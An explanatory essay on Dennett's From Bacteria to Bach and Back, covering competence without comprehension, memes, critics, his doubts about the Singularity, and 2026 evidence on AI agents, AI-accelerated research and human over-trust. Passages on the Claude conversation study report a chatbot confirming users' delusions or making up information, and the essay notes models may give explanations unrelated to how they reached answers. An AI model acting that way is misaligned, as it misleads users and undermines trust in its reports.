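# Daniel Dennett's From Bacteria to Bach and Back and its warnings about AI

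## What does the book mean by "competence without comprehension"?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher and cognitive scientist at Tufts University who spent some fifty years arguing that minds are physical things with an evolutionary history. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back: The Evolution of Minds*, published by W. W. Norton in 2017, brings that work together in a single account that runs from the chemistry before life, through bacteria and animals, to human language and culture. Its last chapter is about artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers have begun to rely on processes that nobody fully understands. Dennett wanted to explain how a world without understanding came to contain creatures who understand a good deal. His answer rests on the idea of "competence without comprehension". Competence is the ability to do something well, whether or not the doer knows why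 it works, and comprehension is knowing why. Dennett held that, over the history of life, understanding developed out of competence, although people usually assume the reverse.

### Darwin and Turing

Dennett called this reversal a "strange inversion of reasoning", a phrase he borrowed from a Victorian critic of Darwin. In 1802 the theologian William Paley had compared the eye with the telescope and concluded that both must have had an intelligent maker, as Wasserman recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025). Darwin's theory of natural selection requires no maker, only a population whose members differ, differences that affect how many offspring each one leaves, and offspring that resemble their parents. Over enough generations, this process produces eyes and the hinges of mussel shells without anyone needing to know what they are for.

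Alan Turing did something similar for calculation. When he began his work in the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and it seemed obvious that this person had to understand arithmetic. Turing saw how to break the job into steps so small that none of them required understanding. A machine can add 7 and 5 without any concept of number by following a rule to write 2 and carry 1 when given those two digits, and a set of switches can follow that rule. In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, his own summary of the book, Dennett (2018) adds that a machine with arithmetic and conditional branching (doing one thing if a test succeeds and another if it fails) can carry out any computation, given enough time and storage.

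In *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), Dennett calls the two inversions "sibling species". In the older view, a mind came first and produced everything well made. Dennett holds that minds able to design things came last, and that all the world's brilliance "arises ultimately out of uncomprehending competences", in a passage that the philosopher Thomas Nagel quotes in The New York Review of Books (2017).

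### The termite mound and the church

The book's best-known illustration compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which has a strikingly similar outline. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), Dennett described the church as top-down work, with "a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance". Gaudí had drawings and models, and could tell his masons what each part was for. Termites work without a boss or drawings, each responding to whatever is immediately around it, and together they build a structure that none of them has pictured.

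Yet the mound has its shape for reasons. Its shafts and porous walls help ventilate the nest, for instance, and colonies that built stuffier mounds presumably left fewer descendants. This was true for millions of years before any biologist wrote it down. Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*, meaning a good reason for a design or behaviour, whether or not anyone, including its owner, has thought of it. Cuckoo chicks act on one when they push their hosts' eggs out of the nest. So do people who find certain things disgusting, usually for good reasons that researchers are only now working out.

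Not every orderly thing has such a rationale. In some cold regions, cycles of freezing and thawing sort loose stones into neat geometric patterns that look deliberately made but serve no purpose. On Dennett's account, reasons begin with reproduction, since only then can a design spread because it is better.

A mostly friendly review, Rathkopf's *Mental Evolution* (2017), raises the worry that Dennett uses "reason" for two different things, since Gaudí's reasons were thoughts and the termites' are not. Dennett holds that a reason can exist without being represented in a mind. Both buildings have reasons behind them, but only Gaudí could represent his, reflect on them and refine them. Rathkopf sees this usage as more a recommendation than the conclusion of an argument, which seems fair. The choice of word matters little, since a reader who prefers to speak of the "function" of a ventilation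 shaft can still follow everything that comes after.

Saying that the termites want a cooler nest is natural and often useful. Dennett had long called this taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work out its next move from the physics of the chip or from the code, but does far better by assuming that it wants to win and will see the threat to its queen. Dennett was willing to call such systems believers of a sort, as long as the predictions kept working. Comprehension requires more, because a thing can be highly predictable in these terms without understanding why its behaviour succeeds.

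Niko Tinbergen's experiments with gull chicks show the difference between competence and comprehension. A chick that pesters its mother for food looks clever, but it also responds to an object roughly the size and shape of her beak. Dennett drew from such cases the rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension when competence is enough to explain what it does. Clatterbuck (2018) names the rule after him in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*.

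### From neurons to stated reasons

A brain is more like the mound than like Gaudí's workshop. It consists of billions of cells, each responding to its neighbours, and none of them is in charge. The comparison therefore leaves unexplained how Gaudí's brain, made of cells that understand nothing, could design a church from the top down.

Dennett explains competence without comprehension through four simplified creatures. A Darwinian creature's behaviour is fixed at birth. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries things out and repeats what brings reward. Dennett thinks this learning is itself a kind of selection, in which neurons compete to form connections and the connections that bring reward persist. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, has some internal model of its surroundings and can test a move there before risking it in the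 world. It need not understand the model it uses. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also has *thinking tools*, which are things learned or made that extend what a mind can do. Only human beings are fully Gregorian, able to consider which of these tools suits a problem.

Most of those tools come from culture. Dennett uses Richard Dawkins's word *meme* for a way of doing things that people copy from one another rather than inherit through their genes. Words are his favourite example, but wearing a baseball cap backwards is also a meme. Memes vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals, so memes can evolve by natural selection. Selection can build up practices that work without anybody knowing why. Rathkopf takes an example from the researcher Joseph Henrich. In the mid-nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in Australia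 lived largely on flour ground from the tough spore cases of a fern, which they prepared by an elaborate recipe. Only a few of the steps, including mixing the flour with ash, made it digestible, and no individual knew exactly which ones.

Wasserman gives similar evidence from skilled European craftsmen. Nia and colleagues measured 470 violins and traced how the round openings of tenth-century fiddles changed over centuries into the long f-shaped holes of the classical violin, which produce more acoustic power. The gradual change is consistent with makers and buyers favouring the louder instruments that resulted from chance variations in workmanship. Much human design is therefore more like the termites' building than the comparison with Gaudí suggests.

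Children also acquire words without understanding them at first. They repeat the sounds and gradually learn what they mean. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) therefore treats shared comprehension as an effect of using language, not a prerequisite for it.

People who have words can also talk to themselves. Dennett (2020) argues in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"* that this attaches a half-formed thought to a familiar sound, which makes the thought easy to find again. His example is a man reminding himself that he promised Alf a salmon for the loan of a fishing pole, a simple memory that Dennett thought no animal or child without speech could have. Other people also ask a speaker why he does things, and to persuade them he has to look for the reasons behind what he already does. Once he states a reason, it is no longer free-floating, and others can attack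 it or improve it. Gaudí is an extreme example of this development, since he could say why a column leaned and straighten it if the reason turned out to be bad.

Comprehension emerges gradually along the way, and Dennett calls it "both partial and variable, even in our own species". Some students understand a technique deeply while others only learn to use it fluently, and people pass on messages they only half understand. Dennett illustrates this range with a three-dimensional diagram borrowed from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. One axis measures how far people comprehend a change in their culture, another how far they reached it by search rather than luck, and the third how far someone directed it from above. Unnoticed drift in pronunciation lies near (0, 0, 0) and a proof in number theory near (1, 1, 1).

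Most of what people do falls somewhere inside the cube. Rathkopf mentions the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who knew what they were doing when they discovered brain cells that respond to lines, but owed the discovery to a crack in a glass slide. He also imagines a company whose machine-learning system finds that a cancer drug helps to prevent dementia. The company directs an exhaustive search, but nobody knows how the drug produces this effect. Dennett applies the same scale to computers. He considers the question of whether a program "really" understands badly framed, because it assumes a dividing line that does not exist in nature. One can ask what a program comprehends and how much, and the answer may be very little even where its competence is enormous.

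### Can comprehension come from competence?

Nagel agrees that competence without comprehension is obviously real in bacteria, trees and most of what human bodies do, and he finds memes useful for describing culture. But he disagrees with Dennett about consciousness. Dennett thinks the everyday world of colours, voices and selves is a *user-illusion*, like the folder icons on a computer screen that let people use the machine without knowing what goes on inside it. He thinks consciousness is another such illusion. Nagel objects that nobody can be under the illusion of being conscious, since having an illusion is already a conscious experience. The theologian and philosopher David Bentley Hart makes the same objection in *The Illusionist* (The New Atlantis, 2017), calling the idea "rather silly".

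If understanding something requires an inner experience of understanding it, and no arrangement of neurons can produce experience, then no amount of competence will add up to comprehension. Dennett's summary of the book, published a year after these reviews, names neither critic but does address who is having the illusion. Dennett writes that the subject is the controller that keeps the body safe, and that this controller is itself only an organisation of unconscious neural parts. It has the authority to speak in the first person because it can tell others what it is doing and why. He calls consciousness "a perfectly real illusion" and compares it to colour, since ordinary objects can be red although their atoms have no colour.

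The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists and physiologists can explain how colourless atoms reflect light that eyes register as red, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why brain activity should feel like anything. Nagel's objection therefore stands for experience. It applies to comprehension only if understanding requires experience, and Dennett's account of stating and revising reasons doesn't depend on whether it does. Nagel rejects Dennett's theory of consciousness but calls his reflections on AI "informative and wise".

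Hart objects more broadly that Dennett tries to cross an absolute difference in kind by adding up tiny differences of degree, which Hart calls the "pleonastic fallacy." Clatterbuck is far more sympathetic, but she also finds steps missing. She asks how Skinnerian creatures became Popperian ones, and what selects the best move when an animal tests moves in its head, without acting and without an inner judge to inspect the results.

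Dennett admitted that he had skimped on this and offered a sketch. In the simplest Popperian creatures, he suggested, feelings rank the options, so some prospects just "smell" bad. A rat can learn in a single trial to avoid a smell that came before illness. It looks as if the rat has a model it can quickly update, but experimenters can easily fool it, so it has what Dennett calls a cheap substitute for comprehension. Intermediate cases like this count against Hart on comprehension, since we would expect them if the difference were one of degree, but they don't explain experience.

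Dennett's theory of memes draws the most detailed criticism. Hart thinks the theory is circular because words spread when people intentionally adopt them, so words cannot have produced the minds that adopt them. Clatterbuck gives a more exact version, arguing that a new word is useful only if people cooperate enough to use it consistently and can already detect what it refers to. On one prominent view, humans differ from other apes because they can attach words to abstract relations that other apes cannot represent at all. If so, that ability had to exist before the words that were supposed to create it.

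Dennett replied that cooperation, joint attention and primitive imitation could have evolved together, each making a little more of the others worthwhile. This resolves the logical circle, because such loops are common in evolution, but it isn't evidence that things happened this way. Dennett could only suggest that our ancestors' social life may explain why no other species took the same path.

Grabarczyk (2019), in *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?*, doubts that memes could explain comprehension even if they existed just as Dennett describes. Biologists proposed genes to explain how traits are inherited, but "meme", he argues, is only a new name for things everyone already knew people copied. Dennett also relies on the meanings of words without explaining how they pass from one person to another. The Polish *aktualnie* and the English "actually" look and sound similar but differ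 in meaning, and the theory provides no way to determine whether they are one meme or two. If comprehending amounts to explaining oneself, the explanations may also be inventions. Grabarczyk compares people explaining themselves to human experts studying AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The experts can devise a rationale for its moves, but the program itself had none, and human comprehension might be a similar facade.

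Dennett conceded that the book's treatment of meaning was "rather perfunctory" and pointed to other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, for the detail it lacked. When asked whether some memes can spread only among those who already comprehend, he answered "Yes, by the thousands". He did not accept the comparison with AlphaZero, saying that people can keep asking themselves questions in language, which makes their own workings somewhat easier to reconstruct than the program's.

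That answer shows that self-explanation can improve, though people can question themselves at length and still arrive at a flattering story. Grabarczyk suggests a better safeguard. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he points out that a community judges its members' reasons and rejects bad ones, which makes reasoning more than persuasion. He adds that this account need not mention memes. Rathkopf, too, suspects that memes will explain most where comprehension is low and copying is strict, which is the early part of Dennett's sequence, not the end. We can explain how competence leads to comprehension without a general theory of memes, so long as people can take up the practice of giving reasons before they fully understand it, and others then hold them to it.

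## Why did Dennett doubt the Singularity, and what has happened since?

Dennett always accepted that engineers could in principle build a machine that understands as much as a person does. In his theory, human comprehension grew out of parts that comprehend nothing, so it could also be built out of other parts. But he doubted the *Singularity*, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human intelligence and control. In the book's last chapter, "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design", he argues that the AI of his day was far from it. Those systems were enormously competent, but they lacked nearly everything that had turned competence into comprehension in human beings.

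### Putting evolution to work

The chapter's title refers to a change in how things get designed. Natural selection did all the designing until a few thousand years ago, when people using words and drawings took over some of the work. *No age of post-intelligent design* (2018), a post on the blog On Memetics, quotes Dennett as saying that these intelligent designers have now learned that evolution is "cleverer than we are at some things" and have begun to build technologies that work as evolution does.

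His main example is deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A deep-learning system is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, software measures how wrong each output is, adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. AlphaGo also played against itself, and the software strengthened whatever led to wins. Programmers don't specify what a good position looks like, and nobody can easily work it out by inspecting the finished network. Scientists end up with what Dennett calls a black box, which gives them good answers in a way they can't follow.

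The comparison with natural selection is inexact in one respect. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas the training software calculates which way to adjust each connection. But that calculation doesn't require understanding Go, so Dennett's point about comprehension still holds. He said much the same about Google's translation program in a talk for Big Think, *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* He said the program "doesn't know what it's talking about" when it translates Turkish into English, and that it doesn't have to.

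On Memetics objects that this proves less than Dennett thinks. Even if scientists don't understand the black box, the machine itself might have some understanding. Dennett had argued that comprehension comes in degrees, so he could not rule this out on principle. He needed specific reasons to think these machines had very little.

### What Watson lacked

Dennett discussed Watson, the IBM system that defeated two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. His 2019 essay for WIRED, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, describes AI of this kind as "parasitic on human intelligence". It takes in whatever people have written and extracts the patterns, including "some of our most pernicious habits". The people who wrote the text had already done the understanding. Dennett thought Watson might one day be a component of a mind, but something like a cerebellum, unable to frame purposes or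 build on its own conversations.

According to the essay, these machines did not yet have goals, strategies, or the capacity for self-criticism and innovation that would let them go beyond their data by thinking about their own thinking. *Dennett's Project* (2017), a review by the philosopher Angus Menuge, quotes a similar passage from the book, which attributes "controlled, systematic, foresighted, hypothesis-testing curiosity" only to human beings. The Economist's review, *How humans became intelligent*, also mentions a lack of autonomy and social practices. Nobody had raised Watson, as people raise a child, among others who kept asking it for reasons.

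Dennett thought that supplying all this would be extremely hard. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes the book as saying the job is "orders of magnitude" bigger and harder than AI's enthusiasts had claimed. The WIRED essay compares turning Watson into a many-sided agent to turning a pocket calculator into Watson. Neither statement is based on a calculation, and it isn't clear what units would measure the difference.

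The charge of parasitism also has an exception that Dennett knew about. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, studied no human games. It didn't need them because Go has a definite winner, so a computer can play endless practice games and score them itself. Dennett was right that Watson depended on human text, but a machine can do without it wherever it has another way to check whether it succeeded.

Dennett's forecasts from these years vary in what they rule out. In *The Singularity* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, he compares the idea to an urban legend, with a certain scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. This comparison is about why the idea spreads and doesn't show that it is false. In 2017 he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Afflictor excerpts in *He Argues Humans Have Always Been Largely Robotic*, that "in our own lifetimes" we would see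 only "intelligent tools, not colleagues". That June he told the radio programme Living on Earth, in *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), that the worry was about something "hundreds of years away", by which he meant conscious agents that treat us like dirt or slaves, not AI in general.

### The debate with David Chalmers

On 9 March 2019, before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn, Dennett debated the subject with David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University best known for his work on consciousness. John Brockman moderated the debate and published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019).

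Chalmers defended the possibility of *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than any human across most kinds of problem. He took the central argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose people build an AI with human-level ability, including the ability to design AI. Technology keeps improving, so within a year or two a new version will design AI better than people can. Since people designed that version, it should be able to design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and after enough rounds there may be systems as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse.

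The argument works only if the improvements don't shrink too fast from one generation to the next. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would be less than twice the first one, however many generations there were. Chalmers offered no proof that AI design would avoid this. He also said that human-level AI was "not happening in the next twenty years", but would perhaps happen this century.

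Dennett replied that he agreed with almost all of this and objected only to the emphasis. He said that a bridge across the Atlantic is also possible, but nobody will build one in a thousand years because it would cost too much and be foolish. He put Watson at "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI, and said that making it an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do. Later he reminded the audience how complicated brains are, with 86 billion neurons and perhaps other cells that contribute to thinking.

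The complexity of the brain is a good argument only if AI has to copy the brain. Dennett had pointed out earlier in the evening that the researchers who tried to simulate human thought did rather badly, while those who used whatever worked invented deep learning. The bridge comparison is also doubtful, because half a bridge across the Atlantic is useless, whereas a company can sell each partial advance towards general AI and use the revenue to fund the next. Dennett did not object to the loop of self-improvement itself, so he and Chalmers disagreed mostly about whether anyone should spend time worrying about it.

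### What AI systems can do in 2026

Dennett tended to speak of competence, goals, comprehension and consciousness together, as parts of the distant prospect he dismissed. They have since proved separable, and the evidence on each is different.

Competence has grown faster than either philosopher expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it by *time horizon*. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that they succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that publicly available models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

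In the same round of testing, the models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes years to show. AlphaZero's advantage in Go has therefore spread to a large and valuable part of intellectual work, but not all of it.

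Dennett's picture of AI has dated most in its account of acting on goals. His 2019 essay described AI systems as "not being agents at all". *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. Developers usually make an agent by connecting a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to a program called a harness. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, such as running code, and feeds the results back to the model. This loop continues without a person guiding each step. For example, an agent given a faulty program can read the files, try a repair, see that a test still fails and try another repair.

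Watson never became an agent, but a different pattern-finder did. Dennett may still have been about right that this would take "many person-centuries" of labour. A thousand researchers put in ten person-centuries every year, so an industry working on that scale can do that much work quickly.

Whether these agents have goals of their own depends on the standard used. People normally supply the task, and the agent works out the steps. By the standard of Dennett's intentional stance, that is already a goal of a sort, since assuming that a coding agent wants the tests to pass is a good way to predict what it will do next. The WIRED essay set a higher standard, a system that could reflect on its goals and be "moved by reasons" to change them. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) also separates competence at tasks from agency in the fuller sense,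 and advises against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

Current systems clearly have some of the abilities on Dennett's list, since they have strategies and can pursue goals that people give them. They also have a practical kind of self-criticism, because they can find and correct their own mistakes when a test or a real-world result shows that something went wrong. Their capacity for innovation is uneven. A model may find a new solution to a problem it is given, but METR's failed evaluations suggest that models are still poor at deciding which problems deserve attention, which is a large part of what Dennett meant by curiosity.

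### Do language models understand?

Researchers disagreed about this before the recent gains. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey that asked 480 people working on language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

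People who think that models can understand point to the models' performance on tests of reading and reasoning. Some add that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and ideas, which a model can learn from text. Their opponents reply that text contains only the form of language. They argue that a person knows what "tickle" means from having been tickled, while a model has only text that uses the word. On this view, people who think a chatbot understands them are repeating a mistake from the 1960s, when many users believed that ELIZA, a very simple program, understood them.

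An experiment with BERT, an early language model, shows why good scores can mislead. BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. One question gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose that right for life. BERT then had to choose between the statements "stealing a car is a felony" and "stealing a car is not a felony." Researchers found that words like "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove such clues, BERT did no better than chance.

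METR's November results are hard to explain in the same way. A model can't rely on a stray word to complete a programming job that takes a skilled person 27 hours, has many chances to go wrong and is checked at the end. It has to keep track of how the parts of a program depend on one another, which is at least a good part of what we mean by understanding a program. The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from METR's philosophy test, in which models fell short of human performance at scoring arguments. Scoring arguments means judging other people's reasons, a skill close to the centre of Dennett's account of comprehension. The result doesn't show that models lack this skill entirely, but it is a weakness where Dennett's theory would lead us to look for one.

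Mitchell and Krakauer raise a third possibility, that a large enough model might do everything people do with concepts by relying on statistical patterns no person could hold in mind. They ask whether we should then stop using Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for this and call it a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Lin similarly distinguishes functional from human-like understanding, and recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform.

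Dennett would have had trouble resisting this. In the Living on Earth interview, his example of comprehension was a pupil who, after twelve years of school, can do things and also explain, "not perfectly but pretty well", what doing them involves. A language model can explain its answers too, but it has learned from a vast number of human explanations, so it could produce a convincing one that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A better test would be whether its explanations predict what it does when the problem changes. The evidence of 2026 fits Dennett's sliding scale better than it fits his examples. Current models seem to understand a lot about code and rather less about which arguments are good, and "clueless", his word for such machines in 2015, no longer describes them well.

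### Consciousness

Task scores are very weak evidence about consciousness. In the 2019 debate, Dennett's test was whether a system can examine its internal states, then examine that examination, and so on without limit. He thought humans were the only animals that could do this. An agent that rereads and corrects its notes does something a little like it, though reviewing a written record is not obviously the same as inspecting the process that produced it.

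Chalmers said that talking to a system about its experiences would persuade him most, unless it had learned from a guidebook how to talk like a human. Language models fall under this exception because they have trained on many human descriptions of pain and colour, and would produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Dennett's "hundreds of years" therefore remains untested, since he was speaking of conscious agents.

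It also matters less to the Singularity than he implied. Chalmers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals, and every step of the argument from self-improvement holds for a machine that feels nothing.

### AI that designs AI

That argument now looks less remote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. The possibility of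 such limits was the gap in Chalmers's argument.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the basis for these figures, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. The finding also concerns people working with AI, whereas in Chalmers's loop the AI does the designing.

Some forecasters expect that difference to disappear very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of these forecasters gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. They now all think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In 2019, Chalmers, the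 more hopeful of the two speakers, did not expect human-level AI before 2039.

Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November, ten days before METR released the results of its judgement tests. Designing good evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, since a laboratory that can't tell whether a new model is better doesn't know what to build next. If the forecast is right, models will have to improve within about a year from producing no evaluation that METR's staff could use to doing this work better than people. Models have recently made jumps of that size on coding tasks, but a computer could mark every attempt at those tasks.

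## What did he fear instead, and is it happening?

Dennett thought that talk of the Singularity distracted people from a danger that required no further advance in AI. Maden quotes a passage from the last chapter in which Dennett fears that we will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and end up "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". Ceding authority here means letting a machine's output settle a decision a person used to make.

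Dennett ended a 2015 Edge essay, two years before the book, with almost the same sentence, but there the danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The book's wording holds up better in 2026, when the best systems are no longer clueless about code, because it is about the gap between what a machine can do and what people believe it can do. That gap can exist even with a very capable machine, and its users will have fewer chances to notice it.

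In the essay, Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought to machines, provided people didn't delude themselves about them or let their own skills waste away. Such delusion leads to *over-trust*, or relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. He thought this very hard to avoid, because people read understanding into anything that behaves cleverly and then ask it to do things its designers never planned for.

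Loss of skill is a separate danger because it harms even people who trust a machine exactly as much as it deserves. A driver makes no mistake by always following an accurate GPS, but may be unable to read a map when the GPS fails.

### Why each step looks sensible

Dennett called the process insidious because each step is "an offer you can't refuse". Doing large sums on paper is foolish when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong. Nobody needs to memorise train timetables that are on their phone, and GPS tracks our location better than we do.

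He applied the same reasoning to medicine. He wrote that if a system like Watson diagnosed better than human experts, using its results would be "morally obligatory", and a doctor who defied it would be asking for a malpractice suit. According to an unsigned chapter summary, bbnotes' *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he also raised the possibility that defying the system would be criminal negligence if it were a hundred times more reliable than the doctor's intuition.

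This concession makes the warning harder to act on, because if every step is right, it isn't obvious where the mistake lies. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients have ordinary conditions and 10 have unusual ones. The machine correctly diagnoses 95% of the ordinary cases but only 40% of the unusual ones. The doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Ordinary cases right (of 90) | Unusual cases right (of 10) | Total right |
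|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76.5 | 7 | 83.5 |
| Machine alone | 85.5 | 4 | 89.5 |
| Machine on ordinary cases, doctor on unusual ones | 85.5 | 7 | 92.5 |
| The same division, after the doctor's skill on unusual cases falls to 50% | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 |

A hospital that compared only the first two totals would tell its doctors always to follow the machine. That would be better than ignoring it, but such over-trust would produce three fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred than a more careful division of labour. The last row shows that lost skill leads to two fewer correct diagnoses, even though the machine works as well as ever and the doctor defers only when she should.

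The careful division also requires the doctor to recognise which cases are unusual. Each unusual case she takes over adds 0.3 of a correct diagnosis on average, and each ordinary case she takes over by mistake loses 0.1, so three false alarms cancel the gain from one unusual case. Once her accuracy on unusual cases has dropped to 50%, the gain is only 0.1, and one false alarm cancels it. By then the hospital's advice always to defer is nearly right, but years of following it may have caused her skill to decline.

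### Do people follow wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School, tested over-trust directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

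In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

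People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. With the chatbot available, accuracy rose to 71.0% on problems where the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong, so its bad advice led some people to miss problems they would have solved alone. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it.

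Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one part of a task and keeps reasoning about the rest.

Anyone familiar with chatbots might reasonably have expected this one to solve short puzzles, and the experimenters had rigged it to give some wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. In a later experiment, they paid some participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right, so these participants could see the chatbot failing. They rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. This was a large improvement within only a handful of problems, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

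These experiments confirm the behaviour Dennett predicted, but they do not test his explanation of it. People who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers, though the researchers did not measure whether participants thought the chatbot *understood* the problems. They may simply have thought it was reliable, like a calculator.

Getting a puzzle wrong in an experiment also has few consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million of people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to pick out the relevant conversations and rate, on a four-step scale, the risk that a user would form false beliefs or hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one step of those given by human raters.

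Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, appeared to send its words unchanged, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

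Dennett expected people to cede authority to machines that had already proved better than the experts, but nobody has shown that a chatbot is better than its user at deciding what to say to a partner. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on customer satisfaction may not notice a problem.

The low overall rate doesn't cover every kind of over-trust. Sharma and colleagues excluded purely technical conversations, so a programmer who accepted faulty code without reading it would probably not appear in their figures. They also saw only single conversations, and people who act on bad advice don't always come back to report what happened.

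### Do experts lose their skill?

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI after the centres had introduced it to help. The Decoder reports that, across 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards.

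The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall remained when the researchers allowed for age and sex. But they compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. For instance, doctors might have begun to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations. The study also involved only one AI system.

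If the fall is real, skill can fade even when people keep doing the job. These doctors still performed the colonoscopies themselves, guiding the instrument and watching the screen while software pointed out possible growths. Whether patients are worse off overall depends on how often doctors work without the software and how much it helps when they have it.

### Machines that do the work and machines that train the user

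Dennett did not want people to give up such machines. According to bbnotes, the book contrasts a bulldozer, which moves a heap of earth but leaves its driver no stronger, with a Nautilus machine, a type of gym equipment that builds the user's muscles but moves nothing useful. Dennett thought most AI so far was like the bulldozer. His own Curricular Software Studio had aimed to make the other type, programs that students could set aside once they had absorbed the principles.

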